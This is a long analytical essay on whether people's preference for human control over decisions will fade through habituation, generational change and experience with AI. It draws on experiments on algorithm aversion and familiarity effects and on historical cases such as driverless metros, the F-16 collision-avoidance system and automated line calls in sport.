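# Whether people will go on wanting humans in control: habituation, generational change and the influence of AI

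## What a preference for human control is, and what would count as its fading

Software now helps to decide who gets a loan, what a scan shows and whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Many people still want a human to have the final word. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI about 45 tasks, from booking travel to support in emotional distress. Respondents often favoured letting the AI do much of the work while a human kept oversight or final authority. It is uncertain whether this preference will last, since people get used to new systems and children grow up with ones that their parents found strange.

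A *control preference* is how strongly a person wants a human, themselves or someone else, to make a decision instead of an automated system. The size of that preference is the *control premium*: what the person gives up in money, accuracy or convenience to have a human decide. Suppose a patient's doctor gets 10 diagnoses in every 100 wrong, and the patient stays with the doctor until an AI system errs in fewer than 6. She accepts up to 4 extra errors in every 100 cases, so her premium is 4 points of accuracy. (This assumes that she believes both error rates and minds the two kinds of error equally.)

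*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case close to this one. A hospital in Copenhagen had just started using an AI system to grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays, and the system got its first patient wrong. The team then asked the radiology department's staff what error rates they would accept from human readers and from AI models on this task. On average, the 44 people in the analysis accepted 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The 4.5-point gap is only a rough measure of the premium, because the informal poll asked staff how much error they would tolerate from each reader, not which reader they would choose. The researchers suggest that the gap may also partly reflect fear of errors that nobody has seen yet.

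A premium on human control shows only when people have to trade it against something else, and what they say in the abstract can mislead. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked ways of having their eye tests read. Several commented that nobody should use AI for this at all. In the rankings, though, whether a human or an AI read the test mattered much less than the error rate and whether anyone checked the result. The rankings pool all the patients, so they don't prove that those who rejected AI outright would have accepted it in a trade-off. They are still a reason to trust the trade-offs people make more than their general statements.

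Most of the research concerns a narrower idea, *algorithm aversion*. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, define it as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. The term suggests a mistake and a dislike of machines, but a control premium need not involve either. Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, argues that these choices come from biased evaluations of oneself and other humans, and occur mainly when people feel their identity is threatened. If that is right, the same person may have a large premium for one decision and none for another.

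### Deciding for oneself, or having some human decide

The definition covers two different wants, to have control oneself and to have some human in control. A driver who switches off the lane assistant wants to steer the car herself. A defendant who wants a human judge cannot decide his own case and would be satisfied with any competent human judge.

A machine that takes instructions can partly meet the driver's want. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which 116 people played a game with an AI partner. They preferred a partner whose behaviour they could adjust over one with hidden settings, and judged it more predictable, effective and enjoyable. Adjustable settings don't meet the defendant's want, however, so the two wants could fade at different speeds, and a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

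A person's preference for control does not weaken merely because she hands over the labour. Wheeler and colleagues treat execution, collaboration, leadership and authority as separate parts of delegation. Someone who lets an AI find flights but confirms the booking herself has kept the authority.

### What a choice for a human can rest on

Someone's choice of a human over a machine may depend on how well they believe each would perform, how much they value having a human decide for its own sake, what social norms encourage, and whether a human is available.

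A preference for human control depends largely on what people believe about AI's performance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and avoid the algorithm even when they have seen it outperform the human. In the simulations of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy handed more decisions to it. In one test condition, they revised those beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. People who learn that slowly may still base their preference on how AI performed a year or two ago.

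Other people want a human however well AI performs. Most participants in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. This preference does not appear everywhere. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

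Social norms can make people turn down a machine that they privately trust. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations, and told some of them that the evaluator who influenced their chance of further work would see how often they followed the AI. Those workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% among workers whose reliance stayed private. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Like the patient with her doctor, they gave up accuracy, but they did so to protect their reputation. When Almog later had workers evaluate others, they marked people down for following the AI, even though the evaluators' own pay depended only on accuracy.

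Finally, patients may have no human to choose. Lenskjold and colleagues point to a projected shortage of radiologists, which could force departments to consider an AI slightly worse than their staff. A patient whose clinic has no radiologist left will get the AI, however strongly they prefer a human.

Researchers often cannot tell these grounds apart. In the negotiation experiment of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), users preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, although they did not perform best with the adviser. The study calls this a control premium, but acknowledges that participants may instead have doubted the AI's ability, since the instructions deliberately left out how well it performed.

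### Why more delegation need not mean a smaller premium

*Delegation* means letting an automated system make a decision that a human would otherwise make. The patient delegates once the accuracy she expects to gain is greater than her premium. Her doctor errs in 10 of 100 cases throughout, and four situations are possible:

| Situation | AI errors per 100 | Accuracy gained by switching | Her premium | Who decides |
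|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 2 points | 4 points | Doctor |
| Better AI | 5 | 5 points | 4 points | AI |
| Much better AI, larger premium | 3 | 7 points | 6 points | AI |
| Same AI, smaller premium | 8 | 2 points | 1 point | AI |

An observer who only counts delegated decisions sees the same change from the starting point in every case. Yet her premium fell only where the AI stayed the same, and it rose where the AI became much better. Changes in the other grounds can mislead the observer in the same way. She also delegates more if she learns how good the AI has been all along, if her friends stop disapproving, or if the doctor retires and nobody replaces him.

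A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School shows how much AI's performance alone may affect support for automation. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate occupations twice, first with AI as it stood and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The same people gave both sets of answers, so a change of taste is a poor explanation for the rise.

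The preference would be fading if people gave up less for a human decision than they once did, while their beliefs about performance, the social pressure on them and their options stayed the same, and if the change lasted for years. A lasting change of this kind across a population is called *drift*, and it can go in either direction. To detect it, researchers would have to measure the premium at least twice, separating beliefs from tastes.

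### What the laboratory has measured

Economists have done this once, for the value of deciding for oneself. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. A 2012 working paper describes the design, with 108 participants. Each person in the main conditions first looked at every question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that she, or her partner, would get it right. She learned only afterwards that she would choose between an asset paying $20 if she answered a given question correctly and one paying $20 if her partner answered another correctly.

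If participants had cared only about money, their stated beliefs would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. That figure already allows for overconfidence, since accurate beliefs would have produced an even split. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control. However, in the working paper the most common premium for control was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some avoided control.

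Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published the following year, used a different method. A "principal" had the right to choose a project and decide how much costly effort to put into it, and that effort determined the project's chance of success. She could give this right to an "agent", and she stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to do so. At that minimum, keeping the right and giving it away are equally attractive to her. Each option is in effect a lottery with known odds and payoffs. Later the researchers showed her both lotteries without saying where they came from, and asked what sure sum she would take in place of each.

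If she cared only about the payoffs, the two sums should match. But the 69 principals valued the lotteries from delegation 16.7% more on average, which means they had demanded a better deal before giving up the decision. About 83% of them placed a positive value on the decision right and 16% a negative one. The average value was positive in all ten versions of the game and roughly doubled when the stakes doubled, so it is hard to explain as a small, fixed liking for being in charge.

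These experiments are good measurements of something narrower than the control preference. Participants could hand a decision only to another person, not to a machine. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) separated the possible motives in experiments in France and Japan and found that only a desire for self-reliance was significant, not power or independence from others. That motive fits the driver but has little to do with the defendant. The results also don't show whether the preference changes over time. Bartling and colleagues found that a principal's values in the ten games were moderately correlated, which suggests a stable trait, but each principal played all ten in a single session of two to three hours.

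### Why the trend matters

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without a sudden takeover. On their account, two things have kept these systems roughly in line with what people want. People steer them openly, through voting and consumer choice. The systems also depend on people, since firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence even when nobody asks their opinion. AI that replaces human labour and thought would remove that dependence. It would also weaken open steering, for example because people who lose their wages have less influence as consumers.

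Voting and buying protect human control only while people want it. A voter can back a law that keeps human judges, and a customer can pay extra for a human adviser. If the premium people place on human control fell to zero, elections and markets would still work, but people would use them to hand decisions over to AI. A model that treats the premium as constant leaves out this possibility. Even a lasting premium would not be enough by itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist reducing human involvement, and they add that culture shapes what people want.

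The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what work would remain for people if machines could do every economically useful task more productively. Two of his answers depend on people caring about how a task is done, not only how well. He calls these *preference limits* to automation, where people have a taste for a human doing the task, and *moral limits*, where they believe a human ought to do it. His example of a taste is chess, where the human game is more popular than ever although computers have outplayed the world champion since 1997. The moral cases include firing a weapon and passing a serious sentence. Some hold that only a human can bear responsibility for such acts, and others that a person judging another shares a solidarity with them that no machine could.

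Susskind thinks both kinds of limit may give way. Preferences can yield in two ways. Outcomes may improve so much that they outweigh the taste for a human process, since few people would insist on a human doctor however good the machine became. Or the taste may change, even so far that people prefer music because an AI made it. Only a change in taste lowers the premium people place on a human process. In the other case the premium stays the same, but better outcomes outweigh it. Accuracy alone can't always achieve this. If a doctor errs in only 3 of 100 cases, a machine can be at most 3 points more accurate, which isn't enough to outweigh a premium of 4 points.

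How firm a moral limit on automation is depends largely on the reasoning behind it. Anyone who gives weight to outcomes must accept that some outcome would be good enough to justify automation. Susskind grants that a belief based only on the process could hold however good the outcome, though he expects that as machines improve, people with this belief will ask whether they care about outcomes after all. Friis and Riley found a few occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, where respondents answered as if only the process mattered, rejecting AI even when the survey described it as better and cheaper. But these respondents had to imagine the AI and had not spent years living with it.

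## How a person gets used to something, and when familiarity backfires

*Habituation* is a weakening reaction to something because it has become familiar. A patient whose clinic has used AI for years might habituate to it, so that her premium, the accuracy she would give up to have a doctor decide, shrinks. Or she might simply have learned that the AI makes fewer errors than she feared. This is *belief updating*, which changes her estimate of how well the AI performs but not her premium.

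Psychologists know of several processes by which familiarity changes a reaction, some of which strengthen it. These processes have different triggers and take from minutes to years, so they predict different things about the preference for human control. Most of the experiments did not involve machines, and many did not involve decisions either.

### Greater liking through repeated exposure

In early 1967 a student attended a speech class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag, with only bare feet showing. The professor said the other students' attitude changed from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) opens with this news story and proposes that repeated exposure is enough by itself to improve a person's attitude to a thing. "Mere" exposure means only that the person can perceive the thing, without necessarily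 using it, learning about it or getting anything from it.

To test this, Zajonc showed 72 people invented words that he passed off as Turkish. Each person saw and pronounced some words once and others two, five, ten or 25 times, for about two seconds each time. The words shown most often varied from person to person, so the result could not be due to some words sounding more pleasant. Participants then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each word meant something bad or good, including two words they had never seen. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them no more than twice.

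The result might have arisen because pronouncing a word gets easier with practice, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. The effect appeared for 11 of the 12 characters, and for 9 of 12 yearbook photographs of men. His test statistics imply that the number of exposures accounts for about 7% of the variation within people's ratings of the words and about 12% for the photographs, so the effect is reliable but modest.

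Most of the gain comes early. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two did about as much as going from ten to twenty. Zajonc's explanation was that a new thing puts people on their guard, and they relax when nothing bad follows. He also measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people looked at the invented words. The response to a repeated word shrank and levelled off after seven or eight showings.

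A meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking rose with repeated exposure, levelled off and then fell. This pattern appeared for pictures and other visual material but not for sounds, and it also depended on how long each showing lasted. The turning point does not come at a fixed number of exposures.

How much people like something may depend on how often they see it relative to other things, rather than on the absolute number of times. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, had people rate things they had seen nine times. People liked these things more when everything else in the series had appeared less often than when everything else had appeared more often. The absolute number of showings had no significant effect in that experiment. If this holds more widely, a person's attitude to machine decisions would depend on how often she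 meets them compared with human ones.

If the mere exposure effect applies to control preferences, the first few encounters with an automated decision should remove much of the initial wariness, and later ones should have little further effect. But this prediction is weak because Zajonc's participants were passive. Nothing depended on the characters or faces they saw, and they gave up no choices. Exposure might make an AI doctor seem less strange without changing a patient's reasons for wanting a human to decide. Similarly, a driver can be comfortable with her lane assistant and still switch it off because she likes to steer.

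### When repetition strengthens a reaction

In *sensitisation*, the opposite of habituation, the reaction grows with repetition. A tap that drips at night usually bothers people more at the hundredth drop than at the first. Zajonc expected exposure to improve attitudes only if nothing bad came with it, and wrote that a noxious event would strengthen avoidance instead.

Mrkva and Van Boven found that repetition can intensify feelings even when nothing bad happens. They showed people some stimuli nine times and others three times, once or not at all. As in the earlier research, people liked the stimuli they saw more often better. They also rated those stimuli further from neutral and had more intense emotional reactions to them. The researchers attribute this to salience, because things that appear often stand out from the rest and people react more strongly to what stands out.

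When people already like something, the extra liking and extra intensity from repetition both make their opinion more favorable. When they dislike it, the extra intensity counteracts the extra liking, so repetition may do little to improve their opinion. This fits an earlier finding that exposure increases liking for neutral and pleasant things more than for unpleasant ones.

These stimuli were as passive as Zajonc's, and none caused people repeated trouble in their daily lives, so the results are only indirect evidence that a repeated annoyance would raise the control premium. A more direct test would use a phone system that sends the same caller to the wrong department every week. Sensitisation predicts that she would give up more for a human operator after each call.

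However, each call may lower her opinion of the system's performance, as mistakes did in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments. To show sensitisation, researchers would have to find that her reaction grew more than her lower opinion of the system can explain.

### A moving sense of what is normal

People also lose interest in unusual things as those things become common. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly this happens with the weather. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with how far the temperature was from the county's 1981–1990 average for that week. They also accounted for the county's temperatures over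 the previous 15 years. Some places had warmed more than others, so the same departure from the old average was new in one county and familiar in another.

In the coldest weeks, temperatures 3°C below the old average at first drew extra comment, but they no longer did in places where such cold had returned for more than five years in a row. Comment on humid heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

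The researchers then looked at the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Mood was worse in extreme temperatures, even after people had lived with them for five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on the temperatures but showed no sign of minding them less.

A baseline that moves this fast can hide a very large change. Suppose software makes none of a bank's loan decisions today and takes over another 5% of them each year, until it makes them all after 20 years. Suppose also that customers judge what is normal by the average of the period from two to eight years back, so their baseline is on average five years old. In year 10, software makes 50% of the decisions and 25% seems normal; in year 20, the figures are 100% and 75%. The gap is 25 percentage points both times, so the change never seems to speed up, even when the last human loan officer leaves. Moore and colleagues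 did a similar calculation for the climate and found that, in a scenario with high emissions, an average of 26% of the years in this century would seem cooler than normal.

The weather is also a passive stimulus, since nobody chooses it or hands a decision over to it, and the data track counties rather than individuals. Still, people lived with these temperatures for years and suffered from them, which makes the study more relevant than a slideshow experiment. It is also a reason to be careful about treating fewer complaints as acceptance. If customers stop complaining about automated loan decisions, they may have stopped noticing those decisions but still want a human as much as ever.

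The public's loss of attention can matter even if its preference for human control lasts. Moore and colleagues note that policies tend to advance when a problem has the public's attention, so one that no longer seems unusual may get no response. In the same way, voters who would still pay for human judges might never demand them. The researchers think that acute events such as storms and floods may keep drawing attention. By analogy, a wrongful arrest caused by a software error might still shock people long after they have stopped remarking on routine automated decisions.

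### Accepting what has already happened

People can also warm to a new arrangement within days, before they have had much experience of it. Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, reports three field studies of this effect in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). In this research, people *rationalise* a situation when they see it in an exaggeratedly positive light because they are stuck with it. Laurin expected people to do this more once an anticipated change took effect.

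In the first study, Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city's ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. Those surveyed afterwards viewed the ban more positively.

In the second study, smokers in Ontario reported how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would soon forbid it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Laurin questioned 127 of them again two days before the law took effect and 121 two days after. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that smokers questioned before the ban gave much the same figures as the first time. Those questioned after it recalled having smoked less in the forbidden places than they had first reported, as if the law had taken little away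 from them.

Laurin's third study, whose analysis plan she registered in advance, asked 621 Americans for their attitudes to Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his first inauguration in January, and again in the three days after it. Participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative. Even people who had preferred another candidate, or who thought the inauguration had gone badly, tended to become more positive. So did those who said they had learned nothing new about Trump, so new information is unlikely to explain the shift.

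The evidence is uneven. The bottle survey was small and compared different people, the smoking study measured memory, and people give up nothing by expressing an attitude to a president. All the follow-ups came within about a week, so they can't show a lasting change. The effect may also depend on the issue. Another article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, notes that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, while the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less.

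Still, the two bans resemble the loss of a human decision-maker more than faces or temperatures do, because each ban took an option away from people. If a court announced that software would set bail from 1 March, rationalisation should make approval jump in the first days of March, whether or not anyone had seen the software at work. Mere exposure should not cause this jump, because it needs repeated encounters. Laurin expects that polls taken before any new policy starts will overestimate the opposition to it afterwards. Surveys about automation that people don't yet live with could also overestimate later opposition.

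### Resisting what can still be stopped

People do not always get used to a restriction. *Reactance* is resistance to the loss of a freedom, and it makes the freedom seem more valuable. In a classic experiment, participants who learned they could not choose a certain record as a gift rated it much more desirable.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and react against it when it might still fail. They had 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a mobile phone while driving. Some then read that the government would definitely ban the practice. Others read that there was either a quite small or a reasonable chance that officials would vote the ban down. Everyone was then asked how important it was to them to use a phone while driving.

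Half the participants read a text about the United States, their own country, and the other half read one about India. Both versions gave the same hints about how sensible or popular a ban was, but only the American ban threatened the participants' own freedom. When the ban was certain, people who read about the United States cared less about phoning while driving than people who read about India. When the ban might fail, they cared more, even if it was very likely to pass. When the text mentioned no ban, the country made no difference.

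An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 76 students and a plan to lower speed limits in cities, gives an idea of the size of these effects. Frequent drivers who read that the lower limits were certain to be introduced supported them more than students who read of no government decision, while those who read that the limits still needed a vote supported them less. The two effects were almost equal in size, with standardised regression coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40. Students who seldom drove showed neither effect.

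Both effects appeared within a single sitting. They suggest that the premium on human control could rise while people are still disputing a plan to automate and fall once the decision is final. A researcher who measured the premium during the dispute and again after the system started might mistake its return to the old level for habituation. To avoid this, the researcher has to take the first measurement before anyone announces the plan.

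Reactance should also depend on whether people had the freedom before. A driver whose new car won't let her switch off the lane assistant has lost a choice she used to have. A defendant never chose his judge, so replacing the judge with software may provoke less reactance in him, though he may object just as strongly on other grounds.

It is less clear what happens when AI decides by default and people can still ask for a human. Laurin and colleagues say that partial restrictions provoke resistance, but their experiments varied only how certain the ban was. They add that people may refuse to rationalise some restrictions, however certain, such as a government's announcement that it will arrange all marriages. Automated courts might be another such restriction for people who think it wrong for a machine to pass sentence.

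### Separating habituation from belief updating

To test whether people habituate to automated decisions, researchers would have to hold the system's performance fixed, make sure participants know it, vary only their exposure, and measure the premium before and after.

Suppose a clinic's doctors misread 10 X-rays in 100, and the clinic has several versions of an AI with different known error rates. Each patient says which versions she would choose over a doctor. The clinic then acts on one of her answers, picked at random, so she has a reason to answer truthfully. If she accepts only versions that misread fewer than 6 in 100, her premium, the extra accuracy she requires of an AI, is 4 points. For the next six months, a lottery determines whether a doctor or an AI with a fixed, published error rate reads her X-rays. Then all the patients answer the same questions again. If the average premium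 falls from 4 points to 2 among patients who had the AI and stays at 4 among those who had a doctor, exposure to the AI caused the fall. The patients who had a doctor are needed for comparison because news about AI, or answering the questions twice, could have changed everybody's answers.

Even then, the fall may not be habituation, because patients may not believe the published error rates. Suppose a patient accepts an AI only if she expects its error rate to be more than 4 points below a human's, but she privately adds 2 points to every rate published for an AI. She therefore requires a published rate more than 6 points below the human's, and the researchers record a premium of 6. If six months with the AI convince her that the published rates are right, her recorded premium drops to 4, even though she values a human decision exactly as much as before. The researchers can detect this by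 asking her how many errors she expects, both before and after the six months.

They would also have to keep her choices private, keep a doctor available throughout, and repeat the measurement years later to detect drift.

*Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* (Hamrak and Simonovits, 2026) separated beliefs from attachment to an existing arrangement. The researchers asked 2,016 Americans which of 13 real drugs should be legal, and had them judge invented drugs with randomly assigned harms and other properties. They used these answers to estimate how much support each real drug would get if people knew only its properties. Actual support was higher than this estimate for drugs that are already legal, by a median of 39 percentage points, and lower for illegal drugs, by a median of 13 points.

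False beliefs about harm could have produced these gaps, since respondents mostly underestimated the harm of legal drugs and overestimated that of illegal ones. To test this, the researchers told some of the 3,037 people in a second survey how harmful experts considered a drug. Support for legal alcohol fell by 17.7 points and for legal tobacco by 12.9, while support for legalising illegal drugs barely changed. On average, the information closed only 32% of the gap for alcohol and tobacco and 18% for cocaine, LSD and MDMA.

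Correct information about an AI's performance might likewise remove only part of people's preference for a human. The rest could include doubt about the figures, as well as attachment to the present arrangement, in which humans make most important decisions. That attachment might pass to machines once machines make those decisions. Hamrak and Simonovits varied what people knew about drugs, not how long they had lived with the laws, so their method can measure an attachment but can't show whether it fades.

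## What happened when earlier technologies took over from people

Experiments on familiarity last minutes or months, but people have lived with some machines for generations. Passengers, pilots and players objected to several of these machines at first but later stopped. In other cases people kept a human in the job long after a machine could do it. History is weaker evidence than an experiment, because prices, safety or the law usually changed while people got used to the machine. The cases also differ in what the machine took over, which was often much less than making decisions.

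### Lifts and metro trains

By about 1900, manufacturers were selling push-button lifts that passengers could work themselves, but large American buildings kept employing operators for another half-century. The operators started and stopped the car, lined it up with the floor and worked the doors, and many passengers felt uneasy without them. In September 1945, lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike, stopping much of the city's office work for several days. The strike gave landlords one more reason to want lifts without operators, and automatic controls were becoming good enough for busy towers. Manufacturers fitted emergency telephones and stop buttons to reassure passengers. The economist James Bessen later compared the 270 or so occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010, and lift operator was the only one whose disappearance he attributed to automation.

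The dates fit slow habituation, but they fit an explanation based on wages and better controls just as well. We can also learn little from the case about handing over decisions, because passengers chose the floor both before and after the change. In Wheeler and colleagues' terms for delegation, the machine took over the execution while the passenger kept the authority.

Metro trains lost their drivers in stages. On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, the trains drove themselves between stations, but an employee sat in the cab, closed the doors and pressed the buttons to start. Lille opened a metro with no staff on board in 1983. Paris opened a driverless line in 1998, and in 2011 and 2012 it converted its oldest line, which had used drivers since 1900. Unions have resisted the change most persistently, and London Underground trains still have an operator in the cab.

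Passengers had almost no say in the switch to driverless trains, so their behaviour reveals little about what they wanted. Suppose the only alternative to a driverless train is a bus that takes 15 minutes longer. A commuter who takes the train shows only that she wouldn't travel an extra 15 minutes to have a human driver. She might still travel an extra ten, and that might remain true for the rest of her life. Driving a metro train is also a simpler task than driving a car, because the train runs on a closed track.

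### A fighter jet that takes over from its pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control from the pilot when the jet is about to hit the ground. It levels the wings, pulls up sharply and then returns control. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that it is meant for pilots who have lost their bearings or passed out under high acceleration. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on.

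Engineers had been working since 1983 or earlier on a system that could take full control of an aircraft, and they met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to the slides of *Distrust of Automation* (2021) from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air University that pilots did not really like the system taking full control.

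The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to avoid collisions. To find out how late the system could wait, engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The system waits until a pilot would no longer find its intervention a nuisance, but acts while the jet can still clear the ground. It therefore seldom overrules a pilot who is in command of the situation.

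Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who had seen the system at work more than anyone else. Their trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the two arrows on the display that move toward each other as it gets close to acting, and the fact that it pulls up the way they had learned to.

Ordinary F-16 pilots took longer. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises surveys and interviews from a study that ran from 2015 to 2018:

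| | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in the system | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | about 10% |
| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | about 20% |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

The activation rate seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. In the first year pilots knew little about it, there were many early errors, and some units flew with it switched off. By the third year it was part of their training and trust in it had become universal. But most pilots had still never had it take over, so personal experience can't explain that trust. Lyons attributes it mostly to known "saves", especially a video of the system rescuing a student pilot, which became something of a legend.

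That looks like belief updating, because the pilots learned that the system worked and there is no sign that they cared less than before about flying the aircraft themselves. The slides also contain no trust scores, and the first survey took place after the system entered service, so nobody knows how low trust was during the decades of resistance.

The system's benefits were unusually clear. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and attributes three-quarters of F-16 deaths to the kind of crash it prevents. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that each dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft. Even a pilot who would give up a great deal to stay in control would accept a machine that takes over for a few seconds when the alternative is death.

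In a 2017 article, Lyons and other researchers compared F-16 pilots with many and few flying hours. The two groups trusted the system about equally, although new pilots might be expected to trust it more because they are less attached to the old way of flying. The novices showed more potential for complacency.

### Line calls in tennis and video review in football

A sports official makes judgments about other people, so the job is more like a judge's or an examiner's than the lift operator's job was. Officials also work in front of millions of viewers, who can see their mistakes in slow motion.

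Tennis went furthest. The 2006 US Open was the first Grand Slam tournament where players could challenge a line judge's call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, settle it. For the next 14 years, people made the calls and the cameras corrected some of them. In 2020, the US Open let the cameras make every line call on most courts because organisers wanted fewer people on court during the pandemic. The Australian Open used no line judges in 2021, and Wimbledon followed in 2025, after 147 years with them. A human chair umpire still runs each match.

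In Wimbledon's first year without line judges, several players doubted the calls, and in one match an operator mistakenly switched off part of the system, which then missed balls that were out. The organisers then made it impossible to switch off the tracking by hand during a match, but they did not bring back the line judges. The French Open, where the ball leaves a mark in the clay that an umpire can inspect, has kept its line judges.

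Tennis players had been using cameras to challenge line calls for fourteen years before the cameras replaced line judges. Those challenges made the cameras familiar and created a public record of how often line judges were wrong. The pandemic then prompted the switch. Line calling also suits a machine, because a ball is either in or out and nobody thinks a line judge should use discretion.

English football's Premier League introduced goal-line technology in 2013. It signals to the referee within about a second whether the whole ball has crossed the line, and it has caused very little argument. The video assistant referee, or VAR, was introduced in 2019 and has caused argument ever since, even though VAR is a person, who watches replays of goals, penalties and red cards and advises the referee on the pitch. Fans complain mainly about long waits, goals they can't celebrate until someone has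 checked them, and inconsistent rulings, for example on handball. Since the human review is the unpopular one, football fans' resistance to technology can't be mainly a wish for a human to decide.

Familiarity has not settled the dispute over VAR either. The Premier League's clubs voted 19 to 1 in June 2024 to keep it. Norway introduced it in 2023, and after two seasons, in January 2025, most of the top clubs voted to recommend scrapping it. The national federation's assembly later decided to keep it. In 2024 Sweden dropped its plans to adopt VAR because most of its leading clubs, which their members control, opposed it.

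### Baseball's automated strike zone

Baseball has the best opinion data of these cases because pollsters started asking years before the change. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a "strike", which counts against the batter. Otherwise it is a "ball", which counts against the pitcher. Major League Baseball's Automated Ball-Strike system, or ABS, tracks each pitch with 12 cameras and can make the same decision.

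The league tested two versions in its minor leagues from 2021. In "full ABS", the system called every pitch and the umpire announced the call. In the challenge version, the umpire makes the calls, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can appeal to the cameras by tapping his head. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. The league chose this version for the 2026 season, as Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) reports. In spring training, each challenge had added about 14 seconds to the game.

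#### Players liked the appeal and not the replacement

In a 2023 survey of players and coaches in Triple-A, the highest minor league, 60% preferred challenges, 24% wanted human umpires alone and 16% wanted full ABS. In the league's poll the following summer, the figures were 54%, 38% and 8%, according to Michigan Public. Support for full ABS had halved in a year among people who played or worked under the technology, whereas habituation predicts that support would grow. The shift may partly reflect who answered, since players move between leagues and the two surveys did not reach exactly the same people.

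Major-league players, most of whom had less experience of the technology, were also against replacing the umpire. In a 2025 poll of 134 of them by *The Athletic*, reported by Yardbarker, 63.4% opposed using technology to call balls and strikes, 17.2% supported it and 19.4% were unsure. Some players wanted a human umpire for its own sake. "I think it would be a weird feeling to have everything robotic," the minor-league player Allan Hernández told Cronkite News (2025).

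Other reasons for preferring challenges to full ABS had nothing to do with wanting a human in control. Full ABS led to more walks and a slower game, and catchers no longer benefited from catching a pitch so smoothly that the umpire takes it for a strike. People who prefer challenges accept that some wrong calls will stand. These side effects explain part of that apparent control premium, but how much is unknown.

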